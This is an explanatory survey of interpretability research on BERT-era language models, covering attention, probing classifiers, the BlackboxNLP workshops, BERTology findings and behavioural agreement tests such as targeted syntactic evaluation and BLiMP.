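# Probing and attention analysis of language models in the BERT era

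## BERT, its predecessors and what researchers wanted to know

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a neural language model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict words from their context. When Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced it in *BERT* (2018), it set new best results on eleven tasks, including question answering, in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its designers at Google had not programmed any grammar into it. They could write down every arithmetic operation it performs, but they could not tell from those operations whether anything inside it corresponded to a noun, a subject or a plural.

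NLP researchers started asking such questions about older networks around 2016, as *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts, and the success of BERT and its relatives drew in many more people. Engineers were used to translation systems with explicit syntactic components, but the new systems had none. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) quotes a question from an early translation study: "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?" Linguists were interested because whatever grammar a standard network has must come from raw text and a generic architecture, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) points out. This bears, with many qualifications, on the old dispute over how much innate structure a child needs to learn language.

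BERT is now of historical interest. Researchers ask the same questions about much larger models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the newer work repeats the older debates, above all the one about correlation and causation.

### Predicting the next word

In its classic form a language model receives the first words of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "the children went outside to", training pushes up the probability of "play" if "play" is what the text contains. The probability of a whole sequence of words, or tokens, is then a product, as Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) set out in *Deep contextualized word representations*, with one factor for each word given all the words before it. For a sentence of *n* words:

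$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}).$$

The text itself supplies the right answers, so the method needs no human annotation.

Networks compute with numbers, so each word first becomes a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In a toy example from Linzen and Baroni, "table" is (1, 2.5, 3), "desk" is (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) and "dog" is (2.1, −3, 4). Words that occur in similar contexts, like "table" and "desk", can have similar vectors. Training finds these numbers along with the network's other weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the expected output, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

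Until about 2018 the usual architecture was the recurrent network, which processes a sentence from left to right and keeps a vector, the hidden state, that represents everything so far. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the embedding of the next word. This creates a bottleneck, because once the network has processed "the keys to the cabinet", it no longer has access to its state at "keys". The plural can influence the verb only if the current state still encodes it. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases the problem with a separate memory cell and gates that control how much each new word changes the stored information. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units and recorded five vectors per layer for each word: the hidden state, the memory cell and three gates.

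Peters and colleagues built ELMo from LSTM language models running in both directions, so a word's vector depends on the whole sentence, unlike an ordinary embedding, which is the same in every context. They froze the trained network, passed a weighted combination of its layers to a separate model for each task, and improved on the best published results in all six tasks they tried.

### Attention in numbers

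Attention removes the bottleneck by letting the network access every position at once. It was first added to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops the recurrence and moves information between words by attention alone.

For each word the network multiplies the word's current vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. To update word *i*, it takes the dot product of that word's query with the key of every word *j*, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and turns the resulting scores into shares with the softmax function. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

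$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. Each share $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight. Take the sentence "old dogs bark", with invented numbers and keys of length 4, and update the word "bark":

| Word | Dot product with the query of "bark" | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
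|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| dogs | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| bark | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the three value vectors are (0, 1) for "old", (1, 0) for "dogs" and (1, 1) for "bark", the output is 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). The output is closest to the value vector for "dogs", which received about two thirds of the weight.

Dividing by the square root of $d_k$ matters for training. If the components of query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so long vectors produce large scores, and the softmax then assigns nearly all the weight to one position. Even in this example, "dogs" would have received a weight of 0.87 without the division. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients, which the network uses to learn, become too small when this happens.

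Computing attention weights for every word in a sentence of length *m* gives an *m* × *m* table. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes each row as a distribution over all input positions. These tables are easy to draw and look readable, which explains much of their later appeal.

### The transformer layer

A transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads. Each head has its own three matrices and therefore its own weights, so one head can give most of its weight to the previous word while another gives it to a verb's subject. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix. A small two-step feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both the attention part and the feed-forward part have a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, so each part adds a change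 to the old vector. Averaging alone ignores word order, so the network also adds information about each word's position to the embeddings before the first layer.

In the first of these stacked layers, a head averages over vectors that belong to individual words. From the second layer on, each vector already mixes in information from the rest of the sentence, which is easy to forget when reading the weights. In those layers, "the vector at *keys*" means only the vector in that word's position.

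Vaswani and colleagues remarked in passing that self-attention (attention among the words of one text) might make models more interpretable, and that many of their model's attention heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure. They based this on examples in an appendix. Researchers later studied whether they were right.

### BERT: masked words, frozen vectors and fine-tuning

A model that predicts the next word must not see the words that follow, which is a handicap in tasks where the whole sentence is available. Simply letting the model use both directions would make prediction trivial, because over several layers each word could indirectly see itself. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding words. Their training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) at random, and the network has to predict the originals from the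 context on both sides. A special mask symbol replaces 80% of the picked tokens, a random token replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. Some picked tokens are not masked because the mask symbol never appears when people later apply the model to ordinary text. In a second training task, the model had to tell whether one passage really followed another in the source or came from somewhere else. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all.

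Most of the research used BERT-base, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. For an input of ten tokens, BERT-base gives researchers 120 vectors to analyze, not counting the input embeddings, and 14,400 attention weights from its 144 heads. From here on, "representation" means the vector the network computes for a word or sentence at a given layer.

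Engineers can use a trained BERT in two ways. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer for the task and continue training all the parameters on labelled examples, which takes at most an hour on the specialised hardware that Devlin and colleagues used. In the other approach, which ELMo used, they freeze the network and train only a separate model that takes its representations as input. Devlin and colleagues compared the two on finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Fine-tuned BERT-base reached 96.4 on the development data, and a separate model using the last four frozen layers reached 96.1. Using only the last layer gave 94.9, compared with 95.6 for the layer before it and 91.0 for the embeddings at the bottom of the network.

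These numbers suggest that the frozen representations already hold most of the information the task needs, and that layers differ in the information they provide. Both ideas became central to the analysis literature. But the model on top was a two-layer LSTM trained on the labelled names, which could learn things on its own, so the score does not reflect BERT alone. Fine-tuning also changes BERT's weights, so a finding about the frozen model may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

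### The linguistic yardstick

To say that a network represents grammar, researchers needed a description of the grammar that didn't come from the network, and they mostly took it from annotated corpora. The simplest annotation is part of speech, which labels every word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. Some label sets make finer distinctions. The Penn Treebank set, a standard one for English, also marks whether a noun is singular or plural.

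A dependency tree records the grammatical relations between the words in a sentence. Every word except the root attaches to another word, its head, by a labelled edge. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) use the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. In their analysis, an edge labelled "nsubj", for nominal subject, connects "keys" directly to "are", while "cabinet" belongs to the phrase that modifies "keys".

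English present-tense verbs agree in number with their subject. In the tree, the subject is "keys", which is plural, so the verb is "are". The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so matching the verb to it would give the wrong form. Nouns like "cabinet" that stand between subject and verb and differ from the subject in number are called attractors. Agreement became the favourite test case because the right answer is indisputable and depends on sentence structure.

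One limit of this work, according to Belinkov, is that researchers can test only for properties that someone has already defined, mostly in English and mostly where annotated data exist. A network might divide up language in ways that no treebank records.

### Behaviour, decodability and use

Now take the same sentence, hide the verb, and let BERT fill the gap. What can one find out?

One can test a model's behaviour without examining its internals. The model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Passing rules out the crude strategy of agreeing with the most recent noun, but not that of agreeing with the first noun, which also yields "are". Linzen and Baroni cite evidence that LSTM language models do give the first noun of a sentence undue weight. Better-chosen sentences can distinguish such strategies from agreement with the subject, and much of the skill in behavioural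 testing lies in choosing them. But the outputs alone do not show which parts of the network produced the answer.

Researchers also ask what information BERT's representations contain. They collect the representations at the hidden verb for many sentences, label each with the number of the subject, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the subject's number can be decoded from those representations, but BERT's later layers may not use it.

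To test whether the model also uses this information, researchers have to intervene on the representation. They remove the plural, or turn it into a singular, and see whether the model still prefers "are" to "is". In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) divide the field's methods along these lines into behavioural, diagnostic and causal probing.

A probe can recover information that a network's behaviour does not rely on. Linzen and Baroni describe an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. Given "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", a network should move the main verb's auxiliary to produce "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"; a network that has learned the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "don't". Probes recovered both auxiliaries with high accuracy, regardless of which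 one the network's behaviour relied on. Similarly, a probe might well recover the number of "cabinet" from the representation at the verb, although a model should not use that number to choose the verb's form.

A model can also contain the relevant information when its output is wrong. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), Ravfogel and colleagues trained an LSTM to restore case endings they had removed from Basque sentences. Even on words where the network chose the wrong ending, their probes could largely decode the information needed to choose the correct one.

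Lasri and colleagues argue that a model can use a property only if the property can be extracted from its representations, since further processing cannot create information that is not there. Decodability is then necessary for use but not sufficient. The argument guarantees only that some classifier can extract the property, and that classifier might have to be more powerful than the linear probes most people prefer. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property.

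Sometimes a probe finds information that the model also uses. In a study presented at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Giulianelli and colleagues decoded grammatical number from the second-layer hidden state of an LSTM. Their average accuracy was 0.90 on sentences where the model preferred the right verb form, but only 0.62 where it preferred the wrong one. They then used the probes to adjust the LSTM's internal state in the middle of difficult sentences, and its choice of verb improved markedly. Two years later, Linzen and Baroni judged that very few probing studies offered evidence of this kind.

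For BERT, Lasri and colleagues combined all three approaches on the agreement task. Probes could decode number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs at every layer, but that alone was little evidence that BERT used this information. Their interventions indicated that BERT does use linear encodings of number, with separate ones for nouns and verbs, and that the information passes from noun to verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. A probe trained only on nouns like "keys" would therefore have found a real encoding of the plural but missed the one BERT uses for verbs.

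## The BlackboxNLP workshops and the rise of BERTology

Giulianelli and colleagues presented their work on number agreement in Brussels on 1 November 2018, at the first workshop on analyzing neural networks for language. Until then, such studies were scattered and lacked a shared vocabulary. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, their report on the workshop, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) noted that probing alone went by at least four names: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing, and decoding.

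Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University founded the BlackboxNLP workshop with Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University. They organized it because neural networks had made language technology more accurate but typically harder to understand. In the call for papers, *29.2149, Calls* (2018), Linzen invited work using methods from neuroscience and image recognition, as well as larger versions of the analyses that Jeffrey Elman had carried out on small recurrent networks around 1990. Researchers could also submit two-page abstracts of unfinished work or of work already published outside NLP.

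The workshop received more submissions than its organizers had expected. They counted 75 in their report and 76 in the proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018). Over 600 people at the host conference, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), signed up for the workshop. The programme had three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters.

Some participants changed a model's input and measured the effect on its performance. Søgaard and colleagues, for instance, found that neural parsers handle missing punctuation worse than the previous generation of parsers. Others tested models on sentences built around a single point of grammar, such as where English allows the word "any". Many trained probes, including Giulianelli and colleagues, whose study won the best paper award. Zhang and Bowman gave an early warning about this method when they found that probes could predict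 parts of speech quite accurately even from an untrained network with random weights.

Some researchers also tried to build networks that would be easier to interpret from the start. Hao and colleagues studied networks with a stack, an external memory that suits nested structures and is easy to inspect. When the rest of the network was an LSTM, it made little use of the stack, so an inspectable component doesn't help explain a network that can do the task without it. Other groups trained networks on artificial languages whose rules are known exactly. Recurrent networks learned to match opening and closing brackets in short strings, but generalized poorly to strings longer than those in training.

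No title in the proceedings contains the word "BERT", as the model had come out only weeks before, but two teams were already analyzing attention in the original transformer.

Alishahi and colleagues were troubled that there was no agreed way to tell a good analysis from a bad one. Some participants had simply checked whether their results matched intuition. Some had asked human annotators to judge explanations of a model's decisions, but an explanation that people find reasonable may not describe what caused the decision.

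### From workshop to conference track

The second workshop took place in Florence in August 2019, alongside the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Yonatan Belinkov and Dieuwke Hupkes joined Linzen and Chrupała as editors of the *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2019). In their call for papers, LINGUIST List's *30.963, Calls*, the organizers included the question of how to know that an analysis is valid, which had not been on the 2018 list. BERT had been released by then, and Clark and colleagues presented a study of its attention heads.

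Further workshops followed every year through the fifth in 2022, and the series has continued since. In its first years BlackboxNLP did not get much bigger, at least in full papers, and the growth happened at the main conferences. The 2018 proceedings contain 33 full papers, and NLPExplorer's *BlackboxNLP*, a page in an index of NLP papers, lists 33 items for 2020, including the proceedings volume.

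In 2020 the ACL conference opened a track (a subject area with its own reviewers) called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". The programme chairs explained in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) that understanding the best models was becoming critical as the community pushed for better performance. Yoav Goldberg, a keynote speaker in Brussels, chaired the track, and Alishahi, Chrupała and Belinkov were among his area chairs, so people who had started the workshop were now helping to decide which analysis papers a leading conference accepted. At the same conference, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) taught newcomers the methods in a tutorial, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*.

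The new analysis track received 164 submissions, more than twice the 75 sent to the track on tagging and parsing. After the chairs had moved papers between tracks and set aside those that were withdrawn or broke the rules, 95 remained. They accepted 29 of these, or 30.5%, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). The rate for the whole conference was 25.2% on the same basis, or 22.7% if the papers set aside are included. At the 25.2% rate, the track would have had 24 papers, about five fewer than it did, so reviewers were slightly more favorable to analysis than to other subjects.

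Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP combined in 2020 and 160 in 2023. The analysis track grew faster than any other track that had existed since 2020.

### The field before BERT

Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, surveyed this literature just before studies of BERT came to dominate it. They explain why so many researchers looked for nouns, subjects and tenses. Older language systems used features that people had designed, many of them linguistic categories, and researchers could in theory check how much importance a system assigned to each. Analysts then looked for the same categories in neural networks that had never received them as input.

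The approach dates back at least to the 1980s. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs, and analyzed a version with eight input and eight output units, small enough to describe completely. Elman grouped the hidden states of his recurrent networks by similarity and found that the groups corresponded to lexical categories. Researchers also used collections of hand-picked test sentences to evaluate translation systems in the 1990s, but the practice then became uncommon for a couple of decades.

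Belinkov and Glass concluded from the new studies that networks learn a substantial amount about language, and more about frequent phenomena than rare ones. They were less satisfied with the methods because most studies established only correlations. They cited Vanmassenhove and colleagues, who could predict tense from a translation network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, although only 79% of the network's translations had the right tense. They also cited Cífka and Bojar, who compared several translation systems and found that those with better translations tended to do worse on probing tasks. If that holds more widely, high probing scores are a poor guide to building a better translator.

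Belinkov and Glass also complained that probing had become standard practice without a theoretical foundation and that researchers often judged visualizations by a few examples. They found relatively little work on why a network makes a particular prediction.

### What 150 studies of BERT added up to

Two years after BERT appeared, researchers were calling the study of the model BERTology. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed over 150 studies.

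The evidence on syntax was the most extensive. Researchers could recover much of a sentence's dependency tree from BERT's representations, most successfully in the middle layers, but could not extract full trees from its attention weights. BERT also makes a masked verb agree with its subject, even in meaningless sentences. But Ettinger found that its predictions did not change when she shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or it often doesn't need syntax for its tasks. Rogers and colleagues thought the second more likely, citing an experiment by Glavaš and Vulić in which extra training on parsing made little difference to performance on other tasks. That result supports their view, but it would also be expected if BERT already had all the syntax those tasks require.

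The evidence that BERT captures meaning was more mixed. BERT assigns "to tip a chef" a higher probability than "to tip a robin" and a lower one than "to tip a waiter", so it encodes some information about who plays which role in an event. It represents numbers poorly. Probes could identify names of people and places with high accuracy, yet replacing the names in a text changed 85% of the model's predictions about which expressions refer to the same thing. High probing accuracy for names therefore does not mean that BERT treats different names similarly.

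To test BERT's world knowledge, researchers gave it sentences such as "Cats like to chase ..." and had it fill the gap. For some types of facts, it rivalled methods that rely on knowledge bases, but it was bad at combining facts. In one study, it could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Some of its apparent knowledge was based on stereotypes. It predicted that a person with an Italian-sounding name was Italian, even when this was wrong.

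Rogers and colleagues also concluded that BERT is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than it uses well. Gordon and colleagues could delete 30–40% of its weights without harming performance on downstream tasks, and in some experiments switching off attention heads improved the results. TinyBERT, a compressed version, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT-base and keeps about 96% of its performance. Bigger models usually did better, but BERT-base beat BERT-large on subject-verb agreement.

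The studies often disagree. Using different sets of tasks, some found part-of-speech information in the lower layers and others in the middle ones. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure, does worse than the original when researchers extract syntax trees by one method and better when they use another. For this reason, Rogers and colleagues consider a single test insufficient, although most studies used only one. They also caution that visualizations of attention weights often show cherry-picked examples. Experiments that switch off heads or layers are hard to interpret too, because the same information may be spread across the network or stored twice. Above all, comparatively few studies had tested which of this information BERT uses.

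### Did the analysis change how people build models?

Rogers and colleagues argued that studying BERT has a practical use, because it is hard to improve the model by forming and testing hypotheses while nobody knows why it works. The field has often looked disappointing by that standard. Critics complain that analysis rarely yields advice that people can use and so has little influence on how they design new models.

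Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure this influence. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers: everything ACL and EMNLP published from 2018 to 2023, the works those papers cite, and the works that cite them. For papers from other venues, they trained a classifier to predict the subject area from the title and abstract. In two checks of how well it identified analysis papers, it was right 78% and 88% of the time.

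Raw citation totals can mislead, since a few famous papers collect most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore calculated how often a random analysis paper has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. For 2023, the analysis paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than analysis that year. Most citations of analysis papers came from outside the area, but this was not unusual among tracks.

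They also surveyed 138 people in the NLP community between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on analysis. Of the 138, 133 called analysis important, and 60% of those who did not work on it had got research ideas from it. Most respondents thought NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years without analysis, but more slowly. Those who worked on analysis rated its contribution lower than those who did not. For engineering large language models, 31% considered analysis unimportant, a higher share than for any of the other four subfields in the survey.

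The papers that cite analysis research give more direct evidence of whether it affects the development of new models. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from outside analysis research that the database Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited analysis papers. Over a third propose new methods, which counts against the claim that analysis has no effect on modelling. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside analysis research, 28 were not highly influenced by any analysis work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential work in NLP cites the findings of analysis without being driven by them.

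This is weaker evidence about probing and attention analysis than it may seem. Mosbach and colleagues count a paper as analysis if it aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. Their examples of influence are methods for reducing bias, which cite test sets for stereotypes, and prompting methods, which cite a study of worked examples in prompts. Neither has much to do with what a probe finds in BERT. They also left out papers published at BlackboxNLP, at machine learning conferences and on blogs, unless these entered the graph through citations. The survey probably attracted people who already liked the subject. Doctoral students made up 41% of the respondents, and only five full professors and one industry practitioner outside research took part.

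Belinkov's later review lists only a few cases in which probing guided model design. Findings about redundancy were easier to apply. Once researchers knew that many attention heads do little, they could remove them to save computation. Raganato and colleagues went further in a translation model and fixed attention patterns in advance, since earlier analyses had shown that the model would learn them anyway.

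Several survey respondents objected to the question itself. They regard the analysis of language models as a science worth pursuing whether or not it leads to better models.

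## Behavioural tests: agreement and minimal pairs

Behavioural tests use only the probabilities a model assigns to words. Most use minimal pairs, which are a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one small respect. Researchers compute the probability of each sentence and count the pair as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. This method is called targeted syntactic evaluation. It requires no trained classifier, so the result cannot come from something a classifier learned.

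Take "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and its ungrammatical twin with "is". The probability of a whole sentence is tiny, so researchers work with logarithms. A log-probability is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the word or sentence. The factors that make up a sentence's probability become terms in a sum. Here are invented values for a model that predicts from left to right:

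| Part of the sentence | Version with "are" | Version with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −22.0 | −22.0 |
| are / is | −2.3 | −1.9 |
| on the table | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| Whole sentence | −28.3 | −28.6 |

The model fails if we compare only the verbs, because it gives "is" a probability of about 0.15 and "are" only 0.10. It passes if we compare whole sentences, because the first five words cancel out and the last three are more probable after "are", by enough to outweigh the mistake at the verb. Both comparisons are common in the literature, so an accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

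### Learning agreement from raw text

In their 2016 study, Linzen and colleagues first trained a small LSTM, with 50 hidden units, specifically to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, and used 9% for training and 90% for testing so that the test set would contain enough rare constructions.

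The network was wrong in 0.83% of cases, but a second network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, was wrong in just 4.2%. Most sentences are so simple that the nouns alone are enough to get the answer, so the average error on ordinary text is a poor measure of syntactic ability. The gap was much larger with four attractors between subject and verb, where the full network was wrong in 17.6% of cases and the noun-only networks in up to 84%. Relative clauses were harder than other modifiers. With a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when a word like "that" introduced one, and 25% when the sentence left that word out, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

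The researchers then trained an LSTM of the same size on ordinary language modelling, with no supervision specific to verbs. Its error rate was 6.78%, eight times that of the supervised network, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance, evidently because attractors pulled its predictions towards the wrong form. Google's best language model of the time, with 1.04 billion parameters, did only slightly better. It chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, against 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word does not provide enough signal to learn agreement.

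Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages and tuned them more carefully. On the 2016 test sentences, their English model came close to the earlier supervised network. They could not say which difference in training was responsible, but the earlier failure was clearly due to the particular models, not to next-word prediction itself.

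They also made the test stricter by removing clues from word meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can find the right verb form by associating barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. They therefore replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", in which "finds" still has to agree with "it". They made nine nonsense versions of each original and used only constructions with at least three words between the two that agree. Their baseline was a 5-gram model, which predicts from counts of word sequences up to five words long.

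| Accuracy (%) | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| 5-gram model, original | 63.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| 5-gram model, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers who did the same task scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, so removing the meaning lowered their accuracy about as much as the network's. Speakers and the network also made some of the same errors. For example, in an Italian phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both tended to make "pedestrian" agree with "rules".

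The English results deserve less weight than the others because they are based on 41 sentences from two constructions, and some of those sentences are ambiguous. For example, "needs" can be a noun after "if you have any questions or".

### Constructed pairs

Hard sentences are rare in real text, which also contains accidental clues. Marvin and Linzen therefore generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). The simplest template combines "the", a noun and a verb to give "the author laughs" and "the author laugh". Separate lists for people and things prevent combinations like "the apple laughs".

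Besides agreement, the pairs cover reflexive pronouns ("the senators embarrassed themselves", not "herself") and negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that, roughly, need a negation. "No students have ever lived here" is fine, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not. These sentences differ in their first word, but the violation appears only at "ever", so one cannot compare two forms of a single word. Marvin and Linzen therefore scored whole sentences.

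Their LSTM had 94% accuracy on simple agreement and 50% on verbs that follow an object relative clause, as in "the farmer that the parents love swims". People scored 85% on the latter. The LSTM's accuracy on these sentences depended on whether the nouns were singular or plural, so it wasn't simply guessing. It was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, 50% when both were plural, and 18% when the subject was plural and the other noun singular. One would expect this pattern from a model that favours singular verbs and also agrees with the wrong noun.

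Marvin and Linzen also trained an LSTM to predict both the next word and a label for each word's role in the sentence's structure. This raised accuracy from 61% to 81% on long-distance agreement between a subject and the second of two joined verbs, but it hardly helped with agreement after object relative clauses.

The models did poorly on the pairs with "ever", which is grammatical after "no students" but not after "most students". On the simple pairs, a 5-gram model was right only 6% of the time, apparently because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". The LSTM was right 40% of the time. Its word-by-word probabilities suggest that it distinguished the two sentences once it reached "ever", but the difference was usually too small to offset the higher probability of "most students". Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that this contrast was less successful and hard to interpret.

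### Scoring a model that looks both ways

These tests have to be adapted for BERT. It predicts a masked word from the words on both sides, so its predictions can't be multiplied from left to right to give a sentence's probability. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) masked only the verb in each sentence and compared BERT's scores for the two verb forms in that position.

The method cannot use every test sentence. Goldberg had to drop the pairs with "ever" because they differ in more than one place. He also dropped sentences with "is" or "are" from the set taken from real text, because the words that follow can reveal the correct form, as "students" does in "the boys are students". Finally, he dropped every verb with a form that is not a single item in BERT's vocabulary. This removed 23,368 of Marvin and Linzen's 152,300 agreement and reflexive pairs, including those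 with "swims", which had been a difficult verb for the LSTM.

On the 2016 Wikipedia sentences BERT-base reached an accuracy of 0.97 with one attractor and the same with four. On the English nonsense sentences it reached 0.83, where the LSTM had 0.74. The results on the constructed pairs were also high. In the table below, the figures for the LSTM and for people come from Marvin and Linzen and those for BERT-base from Goldberg:

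| Construction | Example | LSTM | BERT-base | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author **laughs** | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Verb in a subordinate clause | The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Distant second verb | The manager writes in a journal every day and **likes** to watch television shows | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
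| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted **himself** | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Goldberg had expected BERT to do worse than an LSTM because attention captures word order only through the position information in the embeddings. He also warned that the scores are not strictly comparable, since BERT had more training text and could use the words after the verb. Still, the gaps are large, and it is hard to see how "bad" in "the game that the guard hates is bad" could help choose between "is" and "are".

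To score a whole sentence with a masked model, researchers mask each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the originals. The result is the pseudo-log-likelihood. For a sentence *S* with words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid S \text{ with } w_i \text{ masked}).$$

Pseudo-log-likelihood makes it possible to test pairs of sentences that differ in two places, but it requires running the model once per word. It is called "pseudo" because each term depends on words that other terms predict, so the sum is not in general the logarithm of a probability for the sentence. An agreement error also lowers the score twice. In "the keys to the cabinet is on the table", "is" is improbable given "keys", and "keys" is improbable given "is". When the vocabulary splits a word into pieces, a visible piece can also make a masked one easier to predict. Newman, Ang and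 colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using only verbs whose two forms are both single vocabulary items.

### BLiMP: sixty-seven contrasts

By 2019 there were many such tests, each covering a handful of constructions with its own scoring method. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) provided a common benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. The sets cover twelve phenomena, from agreement to the rules for quantifiers like "at most". Linguists wrote templates, and scripts filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, whereas earlier generated datasets had used fewer than 200. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one.

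Twenty English speakers each judged five pairs from every set. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer in 96.4% of cases, and individual speakers matched it in 88.6%. Warstadt and colleagues compared models with the individual figure. The best model they tested was GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had released that year and that predicts text from left to right.

| Accuracy (%) | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
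|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 sets | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Reflexive pronouns agreeing with their noun | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

Islands are phrases from which a question word cannot move to the front of the sentence. English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?", where "which" has left "bikes" behind. GPT-2 was close to people on agreement but well behind them on islands. Even on agreement, its accuracy fell by 22 points when an attractor came between the subject and the verb.

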